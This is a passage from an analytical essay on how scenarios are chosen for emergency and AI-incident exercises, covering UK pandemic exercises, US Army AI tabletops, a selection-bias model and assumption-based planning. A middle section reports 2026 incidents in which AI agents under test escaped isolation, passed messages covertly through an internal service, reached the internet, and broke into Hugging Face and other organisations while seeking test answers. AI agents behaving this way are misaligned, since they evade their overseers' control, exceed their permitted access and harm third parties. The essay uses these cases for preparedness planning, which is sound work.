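The scenario's influence on what planners bought is easier to see in Britain's pandemic preparations than in the armed forces, because pandemic planners had no fleets or regiments to protect. They assumed the next pandemic would be influenza, a reasonable first guess since influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The 2011 strategy stated that the government would not be able to stop the virus from spreading, and concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services going. It suggested that planners could adapt these arrangements to another disease, such as SARS.

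The government also bought drugs to suit the assumption. By 2013, according to the National Audit Office, it had spent £424 million on Tamiflu, an influenza treatment that doesn't work against coronaviruses. Masks in the pandemic stockpile were more adaptable because they can help against many diseases that spread through the air.

In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which tested the UK's influenza plans. The scenario opened in the seventh week of a pandemic, with the virus already widespread and up to half the population likely to fall ill. *The report on Exercise Cygnus*, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published in 2023, lists objectives such as coordinating public messages, coping with excess deaths and finding problems in prisons. None of the listed objectives was to stop the virus from spreading. That is understandable for a scenario set in week seven, but the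 late start meant that players skipped the weeks when contact tracing and border controls might have mattered most.

Cygnus still showed that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, even one caused by influenza, the disease the planners had chosen. Testing a familiar event can reveal serious weaknesses, and the choice of influenza does not account for everything that went wrong later.

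Health officials had also rehearsed their response to a coronavirus eight months before Cygnus. In Exercise Alice, a much smaller tabletop exercise in February 2016, they assumed that travellers had brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) to Britain. South Korea had struggled with an outbreak of the disease the year before. Participants discussed protective equipment and contact tracing, and asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a patient. The government had to deal with these subjects, among others, in a hurry in 2020.

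The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found that the 2011 strategy was out of date, focused on one type of pandemic and did not adequately address prevention. It also found that ministers and officials virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived. The Inquiry criticised the failure to act on the findings of earlier exercises.

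In Exercise Alice, officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak and recorded useful lessons, but the government didn't turn enough of them into working arrangements. A lack of imagination therefore can't easily explain everything that went wrong, and more scenarios would not have fixed the failure to act on those lessons. The lessons may have got less attention because influenza remained the official planning assumption, with its own strategy and stockpile, while MERS was a side topic. If so, the influenza scenario did harm in two ways, by leading planners to buy for one disease and by making it easier to put off preparing for another.

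Acting on the findings of Exercise Alice might not have saved Britain from a bad pandemic. MERS usually spreads much less easily between people than COVID-19, and a system for tracing the contacts of fifty patients could have collapsed under fifty thousand, but officials would at least have had a system to expand.

### Why an enterovirus?

The next national pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, used a novel enterovirus from a fictional island rather than influenza or a coronavirus. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The exercise's three main days, in September and October 2025, covered the virus's emergence, containment and mitigation. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a statement to Parliament, describes Pegasus as the largest simulation of a pandemic in British history.

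The government said that the lessons would apply to other diseases, but its statement gave no reason for choosing this one. *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* (Marsh, 2025), a paper for the board of NHS England, does not explain the choice either. It says that the organisers picked objectives that offered "a reasonable prospect of useful learning" and did not try to test every pandemic arrangement.

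The exercise's scenario most likely came from the government's own list of risks. The PIPP Board's *Planning Scenarios for a Future Pandemic or Emerging Infectious Disease Outbreak* (2022), a paper for the officials overseeing pandemic preparations, gives a central scenario and three variations. The first variation is a novel enterovirus, followed by a coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection. The paper is three years older than the exercise, so the match does not prove what the organisers were thinking.

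The central scenario is meant to fit any new respiratory disease, but its numbers come from influenza. The enterovirus would cause a rather different emergency. The table's first four rows and the 840,000 deaths are the paper's assumptions. The other totals are calculated from these, using the population of 67.2 million implied by the number of deaths.

| | Central scenario | Enterovirus |
|---|---|---|
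| Population infected | 85% | 85% |
| Population with symptoms | 50% | 25% |
| Share of symptomatic cases needing hospital | 4% | 16% |
| Share of symptomatic cases that die | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Hospital cases | 1.34 million | 2.69 million |
| Deaths | 840,000 | 252,000 |

The enterovirus would send twice as many people to hospital but kill fewer than a third as many, and it would be worse for young children. A health service that rehearsed only this disease might ask for children's intensive care beds and say little about care homes, while one that rehearsed COVID-19 would probably do the reverse. It isn't public whether Pegasus used these figures, but any version of the disease that hit children hardest would shift planning towards children's care in the same way.

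There are still good reasons for the choice. Players couldn't just repeat what they had done in 2020, and a virus that can also spread through faeces and contaminated objects would test more than masks and ventilation. Britain has also started to plan less around any single disease. A board paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records a decision to prepare health and social care capabilities that officials could use flexibly against any hazard they face. This is close to what Davis wanted for armed forces. However, the Cabinet Office's public risk register still uses an influenza-like illness for its reasonable worst case, with the other diseases as variations.

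The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, drew on early findings from Pegasus. The government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* promises services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and bigger stocks of testing chemicals and equipment. These would be useful against far more diseases than Tamiflu is. They also respond so directly to the experience of COVID-19 that the government might well have bought them without Pegasus.

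Keeping people ready may be harder than stockpiling supplies. In the House of Lords in January 2026, Lord Scriven said that local emergency groups lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained during the exercise. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, also includes Baroness Finn's point that participants had breaks between the exercise days, whereas a real pandemic exhausts people. Each phase involved about 6,000 professionals, but even an exercise that large can fail to reproduce fatigue.

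The government is also slow to publish. In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls for a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Live play in the first three phases of Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025, and the government planned a recovery phase for summer 2026 and the full report for the following winter. It can say that it is roughly on time by counting the recovery phase as part of the exercise. But even after Alice, the public might wait more than a year for an account of a weakness that players found in September 2025.

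### The Army's AI exercises

The clearest example of an AI exercise leading to new capacity is a tabletop exercise at the Pentagon in September 2025, to which Army Secretary Dan Driscoll invited chief executives from technology and industrial companies. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the Army's own account carried by EIN Presswire, reports that the event launched Project ARIA, the Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence.

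ARIA will supply AI models to soldiers in the field, automate parts of the Army's budget process, and use AI to manage supply chains. The scenarios were classified, but David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy under secretary, said they largely concerned speeding up decisions and reducing soldiers' mental load in a large war with poor communications. Those scenarios closely match the work on models for soldiers but are much less relevant to the budget process, because the officials who write the Army's budget have reliable internet access.

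The assumed war therefore probably didn't determine the whole programme. Federal News Network's *Army’s Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) reports that Driscoll called the meeting to find out how industry could support AI projects the Army already wanted to advance. The exercise may have helped mainly by getting busy executives into a room and committing them to work together. About 20 companies took part, and roughly 11 became deeply involved in the projects.

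The most concrete result so far comes from tidying up old computer systems so that AI can use their data. Fitzgerald said the Army was retiring 33 more systems and merging another 12, and expected to save close to $100 million in the 2026 financial year and about $70 million in 2027. If those figures are right, this work is a good candidate for a no-regret measure, because the savings don't depend on a war happening. But the savings are very weak evidence of whether ARIA would help in the war the executives discussed.

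The second exercise, on 27 April 2026, had a narrower scenario: a future Indo-Pacific crisis in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. Fourteen senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had to suggest AI tools that could help. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the aim was to find existing capabilities rather than write new requirements.

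An exercise like that is likely to recommend AI tools, because the enemy attacks at machine speed, the players work for companies that sell AI or cybersecurity, and the organisers ask them for AI. Somewhat reassuringly, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that none of his 19 takeaways was a specific product. The exercise also looked at old equipment and obstructive policies, which a vendor might prefer to leave out. To test how much the scenario shaped the answers, the Army could give another group the same damaged networks with a human attacker and ask for the best defence, whether or not it uses AI.

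The Army said it intended to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days, or between late May and late July 2026, and to give successful ones to units soon afterwards. Its announcement didn't name any pilots. The second exercise will have produced only plans for capacity until a unit has the tools and the staff to run them.

### A task force with no named event

The US government has also created a body for advanced AI without publicly tying it to a scenario. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement, as printed in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), refers to keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests, but mentions no attack, accident or other event that the force is meant to handle. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director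 Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, a list broad enough to suit almost any event.

STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force's first tasks include examining how the government learns of AI breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how it could respond better with the powers it already has. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play.

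Starting without a named event is useful because officials need to hear about an incident quickly whether the culprit is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that nobody controls. The lack of a named event becomes a problem once the force wants staff or equipment. Clayton has said that failing to be first would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries". A force focused mostly on a race with China might hire intelligence analysts, when an escaped agent would call for engineers who can shut down a data centre. The February report would be a good place to name the events that the force expects to manage, before agencies begin to propose events that suit their existing budgets.

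## Which shocks are tested and which are left out

An agency that proposes events to suit its existing budget will probably do well when it rehearses them. The results may be accurate for those events but still mislead readers about how ready the agency is for others. This is selection bias, and a short formula gives its size.

### When organisations rehearse what they do well

Let *r* be an organisation's readiness for a shock, meaning the chance that its plan would work, and let *p* be the chance that it exercises that shock in a given year. Suppose, for simplicity, that all shocks are equally likely. True average readiness is then E[*r*], the average of *r* over all shocks.

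Someone who reads many years of exercise results will see some shocks more often than others, in proportion to *p*. The average readiness in those results is therefore E[*pr*]/E[*p*], and it differs from the true average by

E[*pr*]/E[*p*] − E[*r*] = Cov(*p*, *r*)/E[*p*]

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *r*), is E[*pr*] − E[*p*]E[*r*]. It is positive when an organisation tends to exercise the shocks it is readier for.

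Suppose Eastmere Grid faces four equally likely shocks.

| Shock | Readiness (*r*) | Chance of exercise (*p*) | *p* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice storm | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Cyberattack by a criminal gang | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Break-in by another company's AI agent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Controllers slowly forget how to run the grid by hand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2975 |

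The covariance is 0.2975 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.0725, and dividing it by 0.5 gives an error of 0.145. Eastmere's board would therefore see an average readiness of 0.595 in the exercise results, when the true average is 0.45.

The error changes sign if Eastmere looks for its weaknesses. With the chances of exercise reversed (0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9), the exercised average is 0.305, which is 0.145 too low. The organisers of GridEx, who try to break the grid, may produce this kind of error, and so may red teams that concentrate on a model's weak points. A board that forgot how the tests were chosen could spend too much.

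A positive covariance between exercising a shock and handling it well can arise because Eastmere chooses shocks it already handles well, or because it improves with practice. If practice is the reason, the exercises are working and Eastmere should extend them to the neglected shocks. The results alone can't show which explanation is right.

If Eastmere knows the probability *p* that each shock is exercised, it can correct the average by weighting each result by 1/*p*. A result about skill loss would then count 4.5 times as much as one about an ice storm. But no weight can make up for a shock that Eastmere never exercises. If it dropped skill loss, the exercised average would rise to 0.65, and even the corrected average of the other three shocks would be 0.57.

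### Why some shocks get more exercises

Most of the evidence about how sponsors and designers choose scenarios comes from people who have run wargames. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) examined ten parts of a military wargame, from the scenario to the eventual audience, for ways it can fail to meet its objectives. They started with failures they knew about, and they admit that their approach is not strictly scientific. In a monograph for a US Army school, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Hanson later proposed using their list of failures to evaluate wargames. The list works well as a checklist, but it doesn't show how common each failure is.

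*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) comes from a working group of 17 experienced wargamers who split into two teams. One team listed the features of useful, well-intentioned games and the obstacles to them. The other worked out how to design a game that would deceive a decision-maker. Its ideas included letting the sponsor lead the friendly side and drawing the game's boundaries to exclude a competing option, such as leaving cyber operations out of a game about missile targeting. This is also expert opinion, with no data on how often such things happen, but it shows how easily a designer could hide a biased choice.

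Sponsors have an interest in which shocks are tested. Downes-Martin and colleagues say one barrier to good wargaming is choosing scenarios to support traditional military purchases. In an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies*, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College describes sponsors who do the planning beforehand, under controlled conditions, and then invite hand-picked participants to discuss the results. He thinks this is probably incurable while large programmes and careers are at stake, and suggests a "wargaming inspector general".

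Downes-Martin argues in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that a game's director has to manage three groups of stakeholders, from the design to the final report, to keep the game sound. The evidence that the American armed services were reluctant to test alternatives to their own forces is more direct, since some of their officials admitted it.

Designers also base scenarios on recent events, sometimes soon after they happen. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that appeared only three months after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, uses an exercise about the attack, with roles including the developer, investigators, sceptics, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents. British officials similarly rehearsed a MERS outbreak the year after South Korea had one. Such exercises probably displace other subjects when an organisation has time for only one or two a year, but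 this is conjecture.

It is easier to win support for a dramatic scenario than for a dull one. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, attributes the popularity of Taiwan wargames partly to people's fascination with a clash between two powerful armed forces. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran its Taiwan scenario 22 times. The subject's importance could explain this interest equally well. RAND's AI games are clearer evidence that designers prefer sudden events, because their scenario rules require an acute crisis.

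Ease of measurement also affects which shocks are tested. Weuve and colleagues warn that a wargame's models steer play towards whatever those models handle well. Rubel recalls a computer simulation that made American tactical aircraft only 25% effective at night. Its programmers had written that rule before crews had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and it remained through several updates until puzzled players complained. A planner who trusted the simulation would have had little reason to explore night attacks.

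Kollars and Schechter (2021) explain in *Pathologies of obfuscation* that the difficulty is greater for cyberattacks. Designers can look up a missile's range, but they have no agreed figures for what a piece of malware will do. Companies and government agencies hold the data separately and often keep it secret. Networks also change quickly. Between the 2017 and 2019 runs of a Naval War College game about critical infrastructure, the financial sector moved much of its work to cloud computing. Kollars and Schechter warn that designers who narrow the scenario to make it manageable can accidentally remove something new that would have changed the game. OpenAI's safety framework has a similar limit, because it sets thresholds only for capabilities the company can measure.

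The people available also affect what a game explores. Downes-Martin and colleagues report that the required experts are scarce and busy with their ordinary jobs. Weuve and colleagues add that people playing a role above their real rank tend to turn to the problems they know. For example, a junior officer playing the president might focus on moving ships. In AI, few outsiders may understand a developer's internal testing well enough to write a realistic scenario in which a test goes wrong. No survey seems to have checked this.

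Embarrassment is better documented, though mostly in practitioners' accounts. Downes-Martin and colleagues write that military organisations are "not wired to fail" and resist games that their own side could lose. Downes-Martin had already argued in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2009) that bureaucratic pressures and players' biases affect how people design, play and analyse games. The UK Resilience Academy's *Wargaming in a Resilience Context* describes a similar problem in civil exercises, where scripts can go unchallenged because pointing out a flaw feels like a personal criticism. I am guessing here, but an AI company might well hesitate to invite officials to watch an exercise in which its own agents escape.

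Even a well-chosen exercise can't correct the public picture if nobody publishes the results. Weuve and colleagues list rejecting inconvenient conclusions as one of the failures of analysis, and many military games are secret. Publication is therefore a second filter, after the choice of exercise. Suppose Eastmere publishes 90% of its ice-storm exercises, 70% of those on criminal attacks, 40% of those on other companies' agents and 20% of those on skill loss. The published exercises would average a readiness of 0.68, compared with 0.595 for all the exercises and 0.45 in reality. A reader who relied on them would overestimate the company's readiness by about half.

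### What happened in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a rough check on which AI shocks the published exercises included. The attack on Hugging Face has the most detailed public record and was unusual because it came from a developer's own safety testing.

OpenAI had meant to isolate many of the agents in its training runs and tests from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May one agent left a note for others in an internal service that supplied them with software. Others replied, and the agents began using the service as a message board. On 26 May an agent used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access around that time.

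OpenAI had two more warnings. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that on 27 June an alert led staff to a cyber test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call team said the test did not need to stop. By 5 July the agents had taken over the software service and crashed it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

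Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July. It discovered the connection the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

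In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the intrusion and acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it before the two companies' teams spoke. The statement didn't mention the earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report.

Outsiders have examined only part of this history. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to cover 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report therefore covers the attack but not the eight weeks of missed warnings before it or the following week, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. An exercise designer who relied only on that report might start the scenario too late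 to include the decision of 27 June.

Other developers had similar trouble. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three companies during testing. The models used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the first of the misconfigured tests took place in April.

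In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an agent got past the controls on one of them, a portal for health insurance statistics, and reached files that weren't public.

On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI agents from several developers had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read business records, including personal data, using credentials the organisations had left exposed. An official identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* in The Indian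 Express.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Australian websites | Indian organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | OpenAI's cyber tests | Anthropic's misconfigured tests | OpenAI's agents; the press accounts don't say what task they had | Research and tests by several developers |
| Harm | Stolen credentials, private code and limited internal data | Break-ins at three companies | Access to non-public files; no patient records found | Agents read personal and confidential business data |
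| Warning before the harm | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | None in the press accounts | None in the press accounts | None in the press accounts |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Apparently Anthropic; the companies hadn't noticed | Unclear; OpenAI disclosed it | The developers, in internal reviews |
| Delay in disclosure | 5 days to Hugging Face's announcement; 10 to OpenAI's | Up to about four months | Unclear; OpenAI apologised in September | Unclear; CERT-In announced it on 15 October |

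At least three of these four cases began in a developer's own research or tests. The trigger events in RAND's published scenarios described earlier involve hostile states, criminals, a laboratory accident or rogue agents of unexplained origin, and none is identified as starting in such a test. This difference affects what players would practise. If the source is a company that wants to help, a victim needs to know whom to call and which records to request, and deterrence and retaliation matter much less.

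The published scenarios match the incidents better in other ways. Robot Insurgency has players respond to a cyberattack by AI agents before anyone knows who is responsible. Hugging Face was in roughly that position between 16 and 20 July, though the attack in the exercise is vastly larger. Hindsight makes it easy to single out the origin of the incidents as the crucial detail, and any scenario will miss some details of a real incident if enough are compared.

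A more serious difference is that exercises announce their trigger events. In the Anthropic and Indian cases, the victims didn't notice anything. A realistic exercise for them might open with an email from an AI company about something its agents did three months earlier. Players would have to decide whether the email was genuine and whether they still had the logs to check it. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* argues that such notices should include evidence of what the agents reached and how the company stopped them. An exercise would be an easy way to find out which evidence victims need.

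It is unclear whether any public exercise before July 2026 assumed that the trigger event would come from a developer's own test. RAND's published scenarios are too small a sample to tell, and companies rarely publish their internal rehearsals. Developers and governments could answer much of the question without revealing any secrets by listing each exercise's date and the assumed source of its trigger event.

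Public incidents are also a biased sample, because developers can review their agents' records and disclose what they find, while criminals have strong reasons to stay quiet. Counting disclosures may therefore overstate how much of the danger comes from developers' tests. According to Eurasia Review, the security company GreyNoise reported in September 2026 that attackers had used AI to exploit print-management software at 395 organisations in 48 countries. This criminal campaign reached far more organisations than were disclosed as victims of the Anthropic and Hugging Face incidents combined.

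RAND Europe's scenario about criminals who use an AI model for cyberattacks seems reasonable. CERT-In found criminal campaigns that used AI agents against Indian companies. The time from break-in to damage fell from days to hours. Some organisations that repaired only part of the weakness suffered a second, larger attack, which an exercise would miss if it ended when the players restored their systems.

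Two other cases are harder to classify. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation into an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. At the end of October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. If that account is right, exercises should include AI developers as targets as well as sources of incidents, and give their suppliers a role.

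### Rare disasters and frequent small incidents

Designers could fairly argue that exercises should prepare people for disasters that happen too rarely for them to learn from experience. A company that deals with small break-ins every month already gets plenty of practice with them, so its exercise should cover an attack it has never faced, even if this makes its scenarios look nothing like its incident log.

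Rehearsing a rare, severe attack can save more on average than rehearsing frequent, minor ones. Suppose Eastmere has 20 small break-ins a year, at $1 million each, and a 1% annual chance of an attack that would cost $5 billion. An exercise that reduced losses from the break-ins by 10% would save an average of $2 million a year, while one that reduced losses from the large attack by 10% would save $5 million. Eastmere should therefore rehearse the large attack first, even though the break-ins are 2,000 times as frequent.

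This seems right as a defence of severe scenarios. An exercise isn't flawed just because its scenario is more severe than the incidents that have occurred. The four incidents in the table did limited damage, as far as anyone has reported, but replacing every catastrophe in RAND's series with something as small as a leaked password would be a mistake.

Exercises should include a likely route to a disaster even if past incidents involving it were minor. OpenAI's agents reached dozens of another company's servers while they were trying to pass a test. Agents that reached the systems of a hospital or a power company could do much more damage. Designers can base severe scenarios on what small incidents show about which routes are open, who notices, and how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act. They should also use other sources of ideas, because some disasters will have causes that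 no small incident reveals.

Focusing on disasters doesn't remove the selection error either. Suppose Eastmere's board decides that skill loss matters as much as the other three shocks combined, because it would make any blackout last longer. Average readiness, weighted by importance, is then (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 3 × 0.1)/6, or 0.33, while the figure from the exercises is still 0.595. Eastmere would overestimate its readiness by more than before, because it seldom exercises the shock it now considers most important.

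### Harms with no opening event

Skill loss and a company's growing dependence on one AI supplier are hard to test in an exercise because they happen gradually, with no single event for players to respond to. A designer can add a sudden event at the end, such as a blackout that grid controllers no longer have the skills to handle, but then the players practice responding to the blackout rather than preventing it in the years before.

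Heath makes a similar criticism of Taiwan games. Designers usually describe relations between the United States and China much as they are now and then add a crisis that starts a war. This leaves in place whatever has kept the peace so far, which he thinks is why players often find the scenarios unconvincing. He argues that wars between great powers usually follow a long period of worsening disputes and hostility, so he recommends building scenarios from research on how past wars began. His criticism applies to games about political questions such as deterrence. The cause of the war matters much less in a game about how many missiles each side needs.

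Limited game time also makes slow harms hard to test. Rubel points out that professional games end on a fixed date, so directors often skip weeks or months of the story to reach the part they want. The umpires then have to assume what the players would have decided in the meantime, but for a slow harm, those decisions are the main thing an exercise should test. Designers can fit half a year into a game, as the exercise in Epstein's study does with six one-month turns. However, the players in the runs he analyses follow a script, so those runs can't show whether real people would notice a gradual change.

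The Hugging Face attack began as a slow problem before becoming a sudden one. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. An exercise about the attack could open on 12 May with a single note asking for a missing file. Players would then receive the later signs one at a time, through different teams, to test whether anyone put them together before 11 July.

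An activation condition can also miss gradual change if only a sudden jump can trigger it. Suppose Eastmere's controllers take ten minutes to switch a substation by hand, and the time grows by 3% a month as they rely more on AI, doubling after two years. A rule requiring retraining when the time rises by 10% in a month would never trigger. A rule requiring it when the time is 25% above the original ten minutes would trigger in the eighth month.

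Eastmere could run this as an afternoon exercise by giving managers 24 monthly reports, one after another, and recording when they decide to act. No facilitator would announce a crisis. Managers who know they are in an exercise will be looking for trouble, so some other figures should also drift upwards for harmless reasons. For example, help desk calls could increase because the company has hired more staff.

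## Checking a plan against events it did not assume

Eastmere can rehearse only a few shocks a year, but it can check its plans against many more without holding an exercise. One way is to take an existing plan and ask what would have to be true for it to work. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for this, assumption-based planning, while helping the US Army think up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that the Army had been extrapolating current trends to a most likely future, which works badly when no single future is very likely. Dewar's method needs only documents, interviews and time, whereas scenario discovery, which also begins with a plan, needs a computer model.

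### Dewar's five steps

Planners first list the plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. The RAND team found 23 in the Army's draft concept for future warfare, eight of them implicit. To find implicit assumptions, the team recommends looking at the plan's choices, such as a preference for attack over defence, and asking what kind of world would make those choices right.

The second step is to pick the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change were it false. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing because the whole concept depended on it. Its assumption that it would fight alongside other countries' forces was not, because fighting alone wouldn't have changed its plans. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning period.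 Dewar and colleagues warn against discarding unlikely events too early, since planners might once have discarded the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe.

Planners then set signposts for each of these assumptions. The signposts should be hard to misread and hard to fake, which can be difficult to achieve. One of the Army's signposts was the United Nations taking over America's role as the world's policeman, but no single peacekeeping mission would have proved that this had happened.

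The last two steps are shaping actions, which protect an assumption, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of someone with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed and work out what they could do now to prepare.

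The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar recalls telling a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn, so it was less surprised than it might have been but not entirely ready. He admits that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count. According to the 1993 report, following one plan over time can't prove a planning method works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with.

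### A plan that waits for the developer's call

Suppose Eastmere has a short plan for dealing with another company's AI agent in its network. In the plan, the agent's developer notices the problem first, calls Eastmere within an hour, stops the agent and hands over its records. Eastmere then changes the passwords the agent took and repairs any damage.

The plan explicitly assumes that the developer will detect the problem first and cooperate. It also makes implicit assumptions, including that someone at Eastmere will answer the phone at three in the morning and believe the caller. That assumption isn't load-bearing, because a missed call would only delay the plan by a few hours. The two explicit assumptions are load-bearing. If the developer doesn't notice the problem, the plan never starts, and if it doesn't share the agent's records, Eastmere won't know which passwords to change.

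Both assumptions can also fail. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026 before OpenAI knew they were responsible, and Anthropic did not disclose its models' break-ins until months after the first one. Cooperation is a safer assumption for large developers, since both companies eventually admitted what had happened. But it fails completely if a criminal is running an open-weight model, because no developer can stop the agent or supply its records.

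| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the problem first | A victim elsewhere finds an intrusion before the developer does | Agree on a shared test in which a harmless agent enters a dummy network and Eastmere times the developer's call | Monitor for intruding agents and keep Eastmere's own logs for at least six months |
| The developer cooperates | The developer hands over the test agent's records late or incomplete | Sign a contract that requires a call within an hour and records within four | Retain investigators who can work from Eastmere's logs alone, and prepare to cut off all outside agents |

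The first signpost appeared in July 2026, so Eastmere should already be funding the hedges in that row. A developer's annual letter saying its monitoring is excellent would be a poor signpost, because the developer could write the same letter even if the monitoring were bad.

A more serious limit of the shaping actions is that Eastmere can sign contracts with its own suppliers, but the agent in its network might come from a test by a company it has never dealt with. The hedges are therefore probably worth more than the contract, and they also help against criminals.

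But hedges also rest on assumptions. Dewar warns that planning can introduce new weaknesses that people overlook in their enthusiasm for the solution. If Eastmere cuts off all outside agents, its controllers may have to run parts of the grid by hand, a skill they may have gradually lost. Eastmere would have to repeat the five steps with the revised plan.

The method can also miss events that break assumptions nobody has noticed. A pandemic, for example, would come up only if somebody noticed that the plan assumes enough healthy controllers. Dewar argues that scenarios built from broken assumptions are always relevant to the organisation, but he doesn't claim that they form a complete set.

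### A regret table for four events

A government that has found the weak assumptions in its plan must still decide how to divide its budget between dangers. Suppose it can afford only one of three equally priced packages. One prepares for rogue agents and another for a state cyberattack. The third buys capabilities useful against both, such as staff who understand AI, backup communications and a fast way to make emergency payments. This last package resembles the no-regret measures that players in RAND's games asked for.

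The table gives each of the three packages an invented score out of ten for how well it would cope with each of four trigger events. The number in brackets is the regret, which is the best score for that event minus the package's own score.

| Package | Rogue agents | State cyberattack | Engineered pathogen | Sudden job loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for rogue agents | 9 (0) | 5 (4) | 1 (4) | 1 (3) | 4 |
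| Plan for a state cyberattack | 4 (5) | 9 (0) | 1 (4) | 1 (3) | 5 |
| Common capabilities | 6 (3) | 6 (3) | 5 (0) | 4 (0) | 3 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should buy the common capabilities, although they are never the best package for either kind of attack. Unlike the cost-loss rule, this rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive for events that have never happened. But because the rule ignores probabilities, a government following it would buy the common capabilities even if it were 95% sure it would face rogue agents.

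That government should specialise. Let *q* be the probability that the event is rogue agents, and suppose the other three events share the remaining probability equally. The plan for rogue agents then scores 9*q* + (5 + 1 + 1)(1 − *q*)/3 on average, and common capabilities score 6*q* + (6 + 5 + 4)(1 − *q*)/3. The plan for rogue agents scores higher when 3*q* is greater than 8(1 − *q*)/3, which means *q* is above 8/17, or about 47%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 50% for the state cyberattack plan.

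These thresholds are high, but an organisation can have legitimate reasons for reaching them. A power company that has suffered ten cyberattacks and no pandemics could reasonably put most of its own budget into cyberdefence if the country's health ministry deals with disease. A national government has less justification for doing this, because it is responsible for handling all four events.

### Who wrote the columns?

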